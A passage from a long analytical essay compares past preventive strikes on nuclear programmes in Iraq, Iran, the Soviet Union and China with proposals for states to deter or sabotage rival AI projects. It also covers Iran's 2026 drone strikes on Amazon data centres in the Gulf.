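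Intense fighting wound down in April without a settlement. The National reported that attackers had again hit nuclear sites already ruined the previous year, so the new bombing may have added little damage. An American research institute judged that the tunnels holding uranium at Isfahan were probably too deep for bunker-busting bombs, and military analysts thought that seizing the material would take hundreds or thousands of soldiers. Bombing the tunnel entrances keeps Iran from using the uranium quickly, but only while somebody watches for digging.

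The strikes stopped visible work at the old plants. In the autumn of 2026, about 16 months after the first strikes, Grossi said he had seen no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. This suggests that the leaked estimate of a few months was too low for the known plants. It is weaker evidence about the programme as a whole, because Iran had good reason not to rebuild at sites that Israel and the United States had bombed twice.

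Iran may be working at other sites. *İran'ın İsfahan ve Natanz nükleer sahaları arasında hızla yer altı tesisi inşa* (Anadolu Ajansı, 26 November 2026) reported a claim by Albright's institute that Iran was quickly building a fortified site inside a mountain between Isfahan and Natanz. Satellite pictures showed activity there from December 2025, six months after the first bombing. The Israeli commentator Bar Shalom wrote in *איראן ממשיכה להתחפר* (2026) that centrifuges under another mountain near Natanz were ready to run. No inspector has confirmed either claim, and a country under air attack could use a mountain tunnel for many purposes.

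### What the inspectors lost

Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost every day. By November 2026 it had no access to any of the bombed sites and had recently visited only one nuclear facility, the Bushehr power station. It could not verify the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Both figures date from June 2025. Iran may have lost some of the material in the bombing, moved it or left it where it was.

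The IAEA also reported in November that it was "increasingly concerned" about the enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared the day before the first attack (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Because the agency has not been able to check, nobody can rule out that Iran has diverted uranium to a weapon, though the lack of a check is not evidence that it has.

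Iran says inspections have helped its enemies. Israel and the United States attacked after critical IAEA findings in both 2025 and 2026, and Iranian officials say the attackers used the inspectors' legal authority as cover. Washington deepened this suspicion in November 2026 by offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, an offer Iran said might tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi wrote to assure Tehran that his staff would protect confidential information. Iran's complaint does not excuse its whole record, because it had legal duties to the inspectors and had concealed nuclear sites long before anybody bombed them.

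Diplomacy had not restored inspectors' access either. In September 2026, the IAEA board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reported that Russia and China voted against putting the matter on the Council's agenda. An Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war ended for good and Washington met Iran's demands.

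Supporters of the strikes emphasise that Iran had no known nuclear weapon and no known working enrichment plant in late 2026, when a year and a half earlier it had been days or weeks from having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. Critics answer that the strikes left a danger the attackers can no longer measure. Whether the attackers are better off depends on whether they can detect a hidden plant in time and bomb it. After Osirak, Iraq hid a secret programme from inspectors who were in the country throughout, which is a reason to doubt that satellites and spies alone will do better.

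### Did threats influence Iran's leaders?

Iran's leaders built Fordow in secret and kept enriching uranium despite years of sanctions, sabotage and Israeli threats of war. If the threats were meant to end enrichment altogether, they failed.

But Iran also stopped short of a bomb for a long time. According to American intelligence, it halted its organised weapons work in 2003, the year American forces overthrew Saddam Hussein in neighbouring Iraq. It accepted the 2015 limits on its nuclear programme under heavy sanctions, and after 2021 it kept uranium enrichment at 60 per cent for four years when it could have reached 90 per cent within days or weeks. Its leaders may have calculated that being close to a bomb would give them some of a bomb's bargaining power without provoking the attack that building one would bring. If so, the attack in June 2025 proved them wrong, but they had still been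 taking threats into account.

The strongest recent evidence on the other side is a disputed CNN report, relayed by Asharq Al-Awsat and based on accounts from seven American officials. It said Iran was studying ways to attack senior members of the Trump administration in Washington with chemical weapons or a bomb that scatters radioactive material. The officials disagreed about whether Iran could or would do it, and Iran called the report baseless. If Iran carried out such an attack, it would be accepting a risk that Saddam refused in 1991. Considering an attack falls far short of accepting that risk, and Iran's supreme leader had just been killed.

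Threats could apparently influence Iran's leaders, though often not in the way their enemies intended. Sanctions combined with an offer of relief produced the 2015 limits. Iran increased enrichment after the United States withdrew that relief, and it shut out the inspectors after the bombing. This fits Schelling's point about assurance, since Iran had less reason to stop once it believed that stopping would not protect it.

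The people who now decide whether Iran builds a bomb are different from those who decided before 2025. The attackers killed Khamenei, who had held back from ordering a bomb for two decades. Grossi warned in March 2026 that the war might convince some factions in Tehran that Iran needed a nuclear weapon for its safety. In November, Iran was arguing that it was not legally required to accept full monitoring while the United States threatened to attack, and Trump was suggesting that he did not need a deal.

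## What happened when governments considered attacking a great power's bomb programme?

Iraq, Syria and Iran were all much weaker than the countries that bombed them. American officials also considered attacking two far larger nuclear programmes, but the United States never did so. Between 1945 and 1954 some of them wanted to fight the Soviet Union before it had many atomic bombs, and in 1963 and 1964 President Kennedy and several advisers looked for a way to stop China from testing its first bomb. In 1969 Soviet officials hinted that they might destroy China's nuclear plants, but the Soviet Union did not attack them either.

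These cases are closer to a contest between the United States and China over AI. Both targets were huge countries with their own scientists, so they could rebuild. Both could hit back, at least at American allies and bases, and American officials expected both to remain rivals for a long time. But a president considering a strike on Chinese data centres today would run a greater risk than Kennedy did, because China could now destroy many American cities, which it could not reach in 1964.

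### The shrinking American lead, 1945 to 1954

Until August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb programme, wrote in early 1946 that if America were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make such weapons before that country became a threat. The military historian Gian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, but that leaders often discussed it cryptically because most Americans thought their country should never strike first.

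Such a war might well have gone badly. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. In May 1949 a committee reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior officers, that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Three months later the Soviets tested a bomb, about four years earlier than the CIA had thought most likely.

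Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) follows the American debate over preventive war against the Soviet Union from 1949 to 1954. The title refers to an advantage that loses its value unless its owner uses it. Trachtenberg found that people well inside the government took preventive war seriously. In April 1950 NSC-68, a major review of American strategy, rejected it, partly on the grounds that Americans would find it repugnant and that a surprise atomic attack would not make Moscow surrender. That August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the State Department disowned his speech. The air force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic sites within a week if ordered to.

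By 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps 100. But the Soviets tested a thermonuclear device that August. The next month President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that an endless arms race might force Americans to ask whether they owed it to future generations to start a war at the best moment. In 1954 a Pentagon study group raised the possibility of provoking a war. The army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, protested that this would betray the country's principles. Eisenhower asked his officers what they would do with a defeated country in ruins from the Elbe to Vladivostok. By the end of the year his official policy ruled out both preventive war and acts meant to provoke war.

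American advocates of preventive war against the Soviet Union never had a good time to attack. While the United States had a nuclear monopoly, it had too few bombs to win quickly, and by the time it had enough, the Soviets had some too. The advocates' argument depended more on America's shrinking lead than on Stalin's temperament. Burdette and Demelash expect a country that already has AGI to feel the same temptation when it sees its rivals catching up.

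### What Bertrand Russell proposed

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the British philosopher Bertrand Russell was "ordinarily a staunch pacifist" but proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Russell had opposed the First World War but supported the war against Hitler, so he was not quite a pacifist. His proposal was also more conditional than they suggest.

Between 1945 and 1948 Russell argued that atomic weapons would ruin civilisation unless a single authority controlled them. He wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly to make the Soviet Union accept international control, and to threaten war if it refused. In 1946 the American government proposed a form of international control, the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would have run all dangerous atomic work, but the Soviets rejected it.

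Russell usually said that he expected Stalin to give way. But in an October 1945 article he wrote that a pretext for war would be easy to find if the Soviets held out, and in a private letter of May 1948 he doubted that they would yield without a war and thought a war would be worth the harm it would do. In November 1948, newspapers reported that he had called for war before Russia got the bomb, and he complained that they had misrepresented him.

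Bertrand Russell later gave conflicting accounts of whether he had supported preventive war. In 1953 he called the story a Communist invention. In 1959 he told a BBC interviewer that it was entirely true and that he did not repent of it. He explained that he had favoured heavy pressure on Moscow, and war only if it kept refusing, but that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". The philosophers Ray Perkins and Douglas Lackey argued in the 1990s over whether such a conditional threat amounts to advocating preventive war.

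Russell accepted that his policy might end in a nuclear attack on a country that had not attacked anyone. But he wanted to make a demand first, and the Soviet Union could have avoided war by meeting it. His policy is therefore a better precedent for MAIM, which also combines a threat with a chance to stop, than for an unannounced strike. It also had a practical weakness, because Stalin had some reason to refuse the demand if the ruin of seventy cities would not have defeated the Soviet Union.

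### How American officials saw Mao

Many American officials described Mao Zedong's China much as their successors described Saddam Hussein's Iraq. Gady (2017) calls it the nuclear "rogue state" of the 1960s, because officials under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson thought it too extreme and irrational for deterrence to work. Mao had told communist leaders in Moscow in 1957 that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would survive and the whole world would become socialist. His army had fought Americans in Korea and attacked India in 1962, and his economic policies had caused a famine that killed tens of millions. The historian Francis Gavin argues in *Blasts from the Past* that the threat from China was far more terrifying than any Saddam posed.

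The fullest history of the American response to China's nuclear programme is *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), by two analysts at the National Security Archive, a Washington group that publishes declassified documents. It reports that Mao's aims were modest. He ordered a full nuclear programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan, because he thought that even a few weapons would raise China's standing. Kennedy did not know this, and one of his advisers recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be the worst event of the 1960s.

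Kennedy worried more about the political effects of a Chinese bomb than about Mao using it. He told the National Security Council in January 1963 that China would be America's chief antagonist from the late 1960s onward, and that a Chinese bomb would endanger the American position in Asia. His officials expected China's neighbours to become more accommodating towards Beijing, and they expected India and perhaps Japan to want bombs too.

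Gavin (2020) argues in *How Dangerous?* that American leaders have long understood nuclear deterrence very well and disliked it when others could use it against them, because even a weak country with a bomb can stop the United States from acting as it wishes. If he is right, a government may call a rival undeterrable when much of its worry is that the rival will deter it.

### The search for a way to stop the test

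In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a long list of ways to pressure China. They included diplomacy, sabotage, a blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, bombing and a nuclear strike on a single target. General Curtis LeMay, who signed the covering note, was known for favouring bombing, but he called overt force unrealistic. He warned that China might retaliate and that other countries would find an American attack hard to justify. He thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese surrender.

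Kennedy had hoped for Soviet help since 1961, because Moscow and Beijing were quarrelling. In May 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, proposed a private talk about China to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin complained instead about an American plan to give West Germany and other allies a share in a NATO missile force. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reports that William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, spoke at one meeting of an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities. The remark suggests someone had considered disguising a bombing raid as a mistake.

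That July Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests. He also told Harriman to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would act against China's programme or accept American action. Khrushchev would not discuss it. He said a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained, because countries without such weapons shouted loudest. He also had a political reason to refuse, because news that he was plotting with Washington against another communist country would have damaged him throughout the communist world.

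American officials then studied how to act without him. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, visited Washington in September 1963 and offered commandos. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could really fly so far inland without being shot down, and said he wanted no repeat of the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Burr and Richelson's documents show why each of the main options looked poor:

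| Option | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Strikes carried out with the Soviet Union, or with its consent | Moscow would not discuss them |
| American bombing with conventional weapons | It would take a great many flights, which China or the Soviet Union might mistake for the start of a general war |
| American nuclear strikes on the same sites | The Joint Chiefs proposed studying them, and civilian officials apparently ignored the idea |
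| Bombing by Taiwan's air force | Taiwan lacked suitable aircraft, and Washington could not have hidden its help |
| Sabotage by agents already in China | The CIA had no such agents |
| A parachute raid by about 100 men from Taiwan | They could damage a plant but not destroy it, and China might attack Taiwan in return |

Bundy wrote in 1988 that all this had been "talk, not serious planning or real intent", but the documents show that there was serious planning. The Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing in December 1963, and Taiwanese pilots tried to fly a spy plane with an infrared camera over a suspected reactor to find out whether it was running. Bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material.

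### The case for leaving China alone

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, made the main argument against attacking. In a study he finished drafting in June 1963, he pointed to a great asymmetry, in that American forces could strike China but China could not strike the United States. Mao would therefore use a nuclear weapon first only if someone was seriously attacking the Chinese mainland. According to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), Johnson's study concluded that even intercontinental missiles would not end this asymmetry. Johnson predicted that China would keep testing its neighbours' defences, fighting small border wars and supporting revolutions.

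CIA analysts broadly agreed that China would not adopt a policy of military aggression or take much greater risks. But in July 1963 they also wrote that China would feel stronger and become more assertive, and a State Department official noted that the two judgements seemed contradictory. They could both be right if China became bolder in small matters but stayed careful about large ones.

In April 1964, Robert Johnson examined the option of attacking China's nuclear plants. He granted that destroying them would remove India's most immediate reason for building a bomb, but he doubted that American intelligence had found every target. He thought an attack would gain four or five years at most, after which China would have rebuilt underground with stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He preferred to keep a covert raid in reserve in case China openly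 attacked another country.

The value of a four- or five-year delay depended on how dangerous a Chinese bomb would be. If the bomb carried a 1 per cent chance each year of starting a nuclear war, a five-year delay would have avoided a risk of about 5 per cent. An attack with a greater chance than that of causing an equally terrible war would have done more harm than good. If the annual risk was 5 per cent, the delay would have avoided a risk of about 23 per cent. Someone convinced that Mao was reckless could therefore have favoured an attack even after accepting Robert Johnson's estimate of the delay.

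Robert Johnson's doubts about the targets were better founded than he knew. American analysts assumed that China would make its first bomb from plutonium, and they mistook a uranium-processing plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. The bomb used uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, so commandos sent to Baotou would have hit the wrong place. Johnson thought China might never be able to finish the Lanzhou plant, but it had begun producing weapons-grade uranium three months before he completed his study.

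On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that letting China test was better than attacking it alone and unprovoked. They left open bombing the sites if war broke out for some other reason. The president approved this the same day. When a senior CIA official raised the subject again, White House staff told him "to keep his mouth shut". Bundy discussed China's programme with Dobrynin again on 25 September, and Dobrynin replied that Chinese nuclear weapons would have no importance against either superpower.

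It is unclear how far Robert Johnson's analysis persuaded the president. Burr and Richelson could not establish that he read the full study of an attack, although he received a short summary. He was also about to run for election as the peace candidate against the more warlike Barry Goldwater, and he wanted to avoid fighting China over Vietnam. Kennedy had died without seeing either study, and nobody knows what he would have done.

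### What China did with the bomb

China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. In August the CIA had predicted no test before the end of the year. China said at once that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. President Johnson played down the test and repeated America's promises to defend its Asian allies. Taiwan's ruler, Chiang Kai-shek, demanded an attack on China's nuclear sites before it could put its bombs on missiles or aircraft.

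The president then asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, how to stop other countries from following China. George Rathjens, an official at the arms control agency, told the committee that Robert Johnson had been too relaxed. He argued that the United States would suffer far more than China would from losing two or three of its largest cities, and that a strike would discourage other countries from building bombs. The committee recommended a much stronger effort against proliferation but not an attack. Gavin credits the committee with preparing the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which Washington and Moscow negotiated together.

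Some of the fears that followed the test were exaggerated. In 1965 American naval intelligence predicted that Chinese submarines would be able to fire missiles at Hawaii within a few years, and navy officials proposed sinking the first such submarine on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s. It exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1967, but for decades it kept only a few hundred warheads, far fewer than either superpower, and it has never used one.

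China did not become peaceful, however. It sent large numbers of troops to help North Vietnam in the 1960s and invaded Vietnam in 1979. American officials believe it gave Pakistan a bomb design and enriched uranium in the early 1980s. If so, it did more to spread nuclear weapons than most of the governments later called rogue. India, which had lost a war to China in 1962, tested its own nuclear device in 1974. More recently, China has expanded its once small arsenal. The Pentagon estimated that it had more than 600 warheads by 2024, up from just over 200 in 2020.

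### The Soviet threats of 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri River and killed about 30 men. Mao probably meant to warn Moscow against putting pressure on the border. He had attacked a country with thousands of nuclear weapons when he had a few dozen at most, and hardly any that could reach a major Soviet city.

More fighting followed, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Kennedy had put nearly the same question to Khrushchev six years earlier. President Nixon told his advisers that letting the Soviets smash China would be against American interests. In September Victor Louis, a journalist with ties to Soviet intelligence, wrote in a London newspaper about a possible attack on the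 Chinese test site.

Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow intended to attack. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister had wanted to destroy the Chinese threat once and for all, while other leaders feared an endless war with a country of about 800 million people. Little evidence corroborates his account.

The Chinese leaders took the danger seriously. Premier Zhou Enlai met his Soviet counterpart at Beijing airport in September, border talks opened in October, and most of the leadership left the capital in case the talks were cover for a surprise attack. Yet China tested two nuclear weapons in late September. The Soviet threats pushed Mao to negotiate and helped end the fighting, but they did not slow his nuclear programme. They also gave him a strong reason to seek better relations with the United States, and Nixon visited Beijing in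 1972.

### Good judgement or good luck

Gavin thinks that if any state could have been expected to resist deterrence, it was Mao's China. The United States tolerated China's bomb, and China built few weapons, remained deterred and soon became an ally in all but name. Burr and Richelson likewise conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good. The officials who feared Mao most had relied largely on what he said about nuclear war. The analysts who looked at the military balance and at China's caution towards stronger opponents predicted his conduct much better.

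But Gavin himself warns that the absence of a war does not prove that deterrence prevented it. Imagine an official in 1964 who thought Mao equally likely to be cautious, with a 0.1 per cent chance each year of using a nuclear weapon, or reckless, with a 5 per cent chance. Mao lived almost 12 more years without using one. The chance of that was 99 per cent if he was cautious and 54 per cent if he was reckless. The official should therefore have lowered the probability that Mao was reckless only from 50 per cent to about 35 per cent.

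Mao's conduct in those years is better evidence of whether he could be deterred than the absence of a catastrophe, but it is mixed. He kept a small arsenal and backed away from a larger war in 1969. However, he had also started the fighting that year by ambushing a nuclear superpower's troops, apparently without expecting such a dangerous response. Like Saddam over Kuwait, he responded to threats he could see but misjudged what would provoke them. Such a leader can be deterred most of the time and still cause a catastrophe.

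Restraint may have been right even if Mao was more dangerous than he later appeared, because the case against attacking depended less on trusting him than on how little an attack could achieve. The American government had misidentified the main target, could not rule out a war in response and expected an attack to delay the bomb by no more than five years. A successful attack would have moved China's first test to about 1969, in the middle of the Cultural Revolution, when Mao had thrown the country into turmoil and would have had a recent American attack to avenge.

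### If the bomb had made China untouchable

Robert Johnson's reassuring forecast and Khrushchev's remark that a bomb would make Beijing more restrained both depended on the United States being able to devastate China whatever China built. If one successful test had protected China from all retaliation, neither man would have had grounds for confidence. Mao's later caution is little evidence of how he would have behaved with that protection. A strategic monopoly won through superintelligence would pose the same kind of danger, because it would protect its holder from retaliation.

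American intelligence mistakes in 1964 were also recoverable. The CIA got the date of China's test wrong by months and expected a plutonium bomb instead of a uranium one, but the United States could rely on its own nuclear forces for years afterwards. If a rival's superintelligence could disarm other countries soon after it started working, a similar error would be irreversible. Governments that feared such an error would be under pressure to strike earlier and on weaker evidence, which would make them more likely to hit the wrong target.

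The closest historical example of a strategic monopoly is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the bomb. It did not conquer the Soviet Union or force it to accept the Baruch Plan, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948 despite the American monopoly. This is some evidence that a government may have a weapon that no other government has without trying to rule the world. But Truman never had an easy way to disarm the Soviet Union. He had few bombs, his planners doubted that they would bring victory, and the Soviet army was within reach of Western Europe. His restraint is a poor guide to what any government would do if it could defeat its rival with almost no harm to itself.

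## Can an AI project be found and stopped as a reactor can?

Israel stopped Syria's plutonium project in one night because the project depended on a single reactor that Syria could not replace. The largest AI data centres are at least as easy to find as a reactor. But outsiders have much more trouble telling what goes on inside them, and an attack on them would leave some of the most valuable parts of the project intact.

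| | Nuclear weapons programme | Leading AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Who can build one | Many countries, given time; even poor and isolated North Korea managed it | Mainly companies in the United States and China |
| Visibility | Reactors are conspicuous, enrichment plants less so | Data centres are conspicuous, but the work inside them is not |
| Threshold for action | Inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched and how much there is | Nobody has an agreed measure of when a model becomes dangerous |
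| What an attack destroys | Equipment, and sometimes the material for a bomb | Buildings and chips, but not copies of the weights or the developers' knowledge |
| Rebuilding | Took years in Iraq and apparently never happened in Syria | Possibly months if the owner can get chips, much longer if it can't |

### Who has the chips

An article for West Point's Modern War Institute reports that developers can use more than 100,000 chips to train a model. A cluster of that size draws roughly 150 megawatts. The article says a single training run could soon need up to a gigawatt, enough to power a city.

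Few countries have anything on this scale. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 per cent. These shares are approximate because the data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of total capacity. Building plans from 2026 also favour the United States, where companies are developing sites of 11 gigawatts in Texas and 7.2 gigawatts in Montana. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans a 5-gigawatt campus, but with American partners including OpenAI and Nvidia.

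China's best models are closer to America's than one would expect from its share of AI chips. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) put China about six months behind. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

None of the countries that American officials usually called rogue is a serious contender to build superintelligence. American export controls bar Iran and North Korea from buying advanced chips, and smugglers would struggle to supply 100,000 of them unnoticed. The two countries that could plausibly build superintelligence first both have nuclear weapons and can destroy an attacker's cities.

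The argument of 2002 is hard to reuse for AI because it needed a single country with a reckless ruler, a dangerous weapons programme and too little strength to do an attacker much harm. In AI, the rulers with the worst reputations for recklessness have few chips, and an attack on either of the two countries with the most chips could start a nuclear war.

### Seeing the building but not the work

Data centres are massive and "hard to hide", says Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). A satellite can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. But even a photograph of the servers inside would not show what they were computing, because the same chips can run a model for customers one week and train a new one the next. At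 al-Kibar, photographs from inside the building were enough to show Israel that it held a reactor.

Suppose a country has 50 large data centres, one of which houses a dangerous project. A rival's spies would have a 90 per cent chance of identifying it, but they would also wrongly flag about 10 per cent of the others. They would then suspect about six sites, each with only about a 16 per cent chance of being the right one. A government that bombed all six would probably hit the project, along with five unrelated businesses.

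Wildeford and Delaney add that developers may learn to spread training across many smaller sites or hide it underground. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda for MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that threats of sabotage can keep AI development slow only if security at the leading projects is good enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but poor enough for rival governments to watch the work and disrupt it. They think that today's projects are probably visible and vulnerable enough, since training takes many thousands of chips, but that this could change.

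A government that sees a rival's project clearly may still not understand its significance. Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM requires leaders to be very confident that a rival is about to dominate them. Most governments currently regard training an AI model as ordinary business and would consider it an outrage to bomb a data centre. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, American progress could take Beijing by surprise.

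Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies don't need to be convinced of any of this to spy on foreign AI projects, and that military hackers need little reason to prepare attacks on data centres, because such work is their job even when the stakes are low. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand the technology, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

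Plans for sabotage would probably exist, but a leader would still have to order the attack. No American president carried out the 1963 plan to bomb China's nuclear sites.

### Where would the line be?

David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. A state cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line.
2. Its rival can monitor that line.
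3. The rival can explain clearly where the line is.
4. The rival is believably able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival is believably willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost is greater than what the state would gain by going ahead.
7. The state takes costs and benefits into account.

Abecassis thinks the lack of a suitable red line is MAIM's biggest problem. He objects that the line Hendrycks suggests, AI research with no human help, would be crossed at about the last moment when anyone could still react. If rivals drew the line earlier, at models capable of such research, they would have trouble telling who had crossed it. A model that gets better at ordinary programming probably also gets better at AI research. A foreign government would have to judge a model's abilities from outside, when even its makers cannot reliably predict them and can improve them considerably after training.

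A state can also approach a vague line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. This may already be happening, if Amodei is right that AI systems are starting to improve their successors. No government has publicly threatened sabotage in response.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend vague limits by comparing MAIM to laws that require people to act in a "reasonable" way, which still restrain behaviour although nobody can define the word precisely. They concede that a threshold such as "AGI" would be too empty to be useful. But they think governments could start with a rough threshold and clarify it in regular talks. If the talks failed, a small act of sabotage would show the other side that it had gone too far.

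The comparison with law leaves out the courts. Two people who disagree about what was reasonable can ask a judge, and both usually have to accept the answer, but the United States and China have no such judge. If American officials believed they were still within the limit, they might see a small act of Chinese sabotage as unprovoked aggression.

Hendrycks and Khoja's better answer is that inspections could allow earlier and more exact limits. Abecassis considers this circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. To get around this, a government might have to threaten things with no clear connection to dangerous AI, and its rival would resist this as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments won't hurry to set up inspections without a strong reason, and that the fear of sabotage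 would give them one.

Historical evidence supports both sides. Iraq let inspectors search the country only after it had lost a war, but in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missile bases although neither had attacked the other. Those inspectors were counting missiles, which is much easier than judging what an AI model can do.

Abecassis would rather draw the line at making advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in data centres. A government can count chips more easily than it can measure intelligence. He accepts that drawing the line there would delay some of AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

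### What an attack would leave behind

Developers save copies of a model as they train it. If saboteurs spoil a training run, Abecassis points out, engineers can restart from the last good copy. Missiles would destroy more, but a copy of the weights stored in another city would survive, and so would most of the people who know how to train the next model. Iran's enriched uranium apparently survived the bombing of its enrichment plants in a similar way, though copying a file is far easier than burying uranium under a mountain.

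Abecassis concludes that sabotage would slow an AI project but not stop it. He has taken part in exercises in which players act out a race to superintelligence, and the American and Chinese teams have often sabotaged each other's work. This has slowed development but never halted it, even when players used missiles. He calls this a limited sample, and the result depends on the exercise designers' assumptions.

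The length of the delay depends mostly on how quickly a country can replace its chips. Elon Musk's company xAI says it built its first giant data centre, with 100,000 chips, in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. It had an empty factory, and Nvidia was willing to sell it the chips. As a hypothetical example, suppose a country has a million advanced chips and buys another 500,000 a year. If an attack destroys 200,000, replacing them will take about five months at that rate. If the country's enemies can also cut off its supply, it cannot replace them.

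Hendrycks and Khoja rely partly on this second possibility, arguing that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. China would find it harder than America to replace lost chips because it can't freely buy the best American designs. France's refusal to rebuild Osirak put Iraq in a similar position, though Iraq then turned to a different method.

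China would gain more than the United States from delaying its rival by five months. The delay could erase most of the American lead and remove the danger of a monopoly, at least for a while. By delaying China, the United States would lengthen its existing lead at a similar risk of war. Wildeford and Delaney note that China could also keep up by stealing the weights of an American model. A reply under their article argues that such a theft is itself a kind of attack under MAIM, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft would also be much less likely than a missile strike to start a war.

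### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

No government has openly attacked a data centre to stop an AI project. The closest precedent came during Iran's retaliation against the Gulf states in March 2026. Amazon said on 2 March that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the UAE and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a site in Bahrain. According to Zawya's *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, this was the first time military action had disrupted a major American technology company's data centre.

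The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to fight the fires did further damage. About a dozen of Amazon's main cloud services in the region failed. Some financial institutions lost service, and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app stopped working, though the bank did not directly blame the attack. In the first days, AP described the disruption as localised and limited. Amazon divides each region into at least three zones so that others can take over when one fails. It told customers to move their work out of the Middle East.

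The damage proved more lasting. A second Amazon site in Bahrain was damaged in April. On 15 September, more than six months after the first attack, Amazon announced that it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of its three zones in the UAE (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Customers who had kept their data only there had lost access to it. According to BolNews, in *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*, Amazon was still working on the other two UAE zones, and the damage in Bahrain was more than its services were designed to withstand.

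A few drones can put a large data centre out of use for months, and spare capacity nearby is little help if the attacker damages several sites. Amazon's guards and fences were meant to keep out human intruders, and fences don't stop drones. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centres are physically vulnerable.

But the outage does not show how long a determined state would need to rebuild. Amazon could serve its customers from other continents and had little reason to install expensive machines in a place that Iran might attack again. A government that believed its survival depended on finishing an AI model would probably spend much more and take more risk.

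The attacks also interrupted ordinary commercial services, including those of banks. Iran does not seem to have been trying to stop an AI training project, and the attacks did not test whether one could be stopped this way. Its Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked the Bahrain site because Amazon supported the American military. The Modern War Institute article suggests that Iran also wanted to punish important American companies and the local organisations that depended on them, and to threaten more attacks if it did not get what it wanted. Losing access to its only records stops a bank from operating, but a developer with a saved copy of its model could continue training wherever it had enough chips.

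In late March, after the first attacks, Iran's Revolutionary Guard named 18 companies as possible targets, including G42, which is leading the UAE's giant AI campus. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments and investors in the region to give AI companies that aided attacks on Iran "No finance, equity, land, and energy". Even so, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued, though insurance had become much more expensive.

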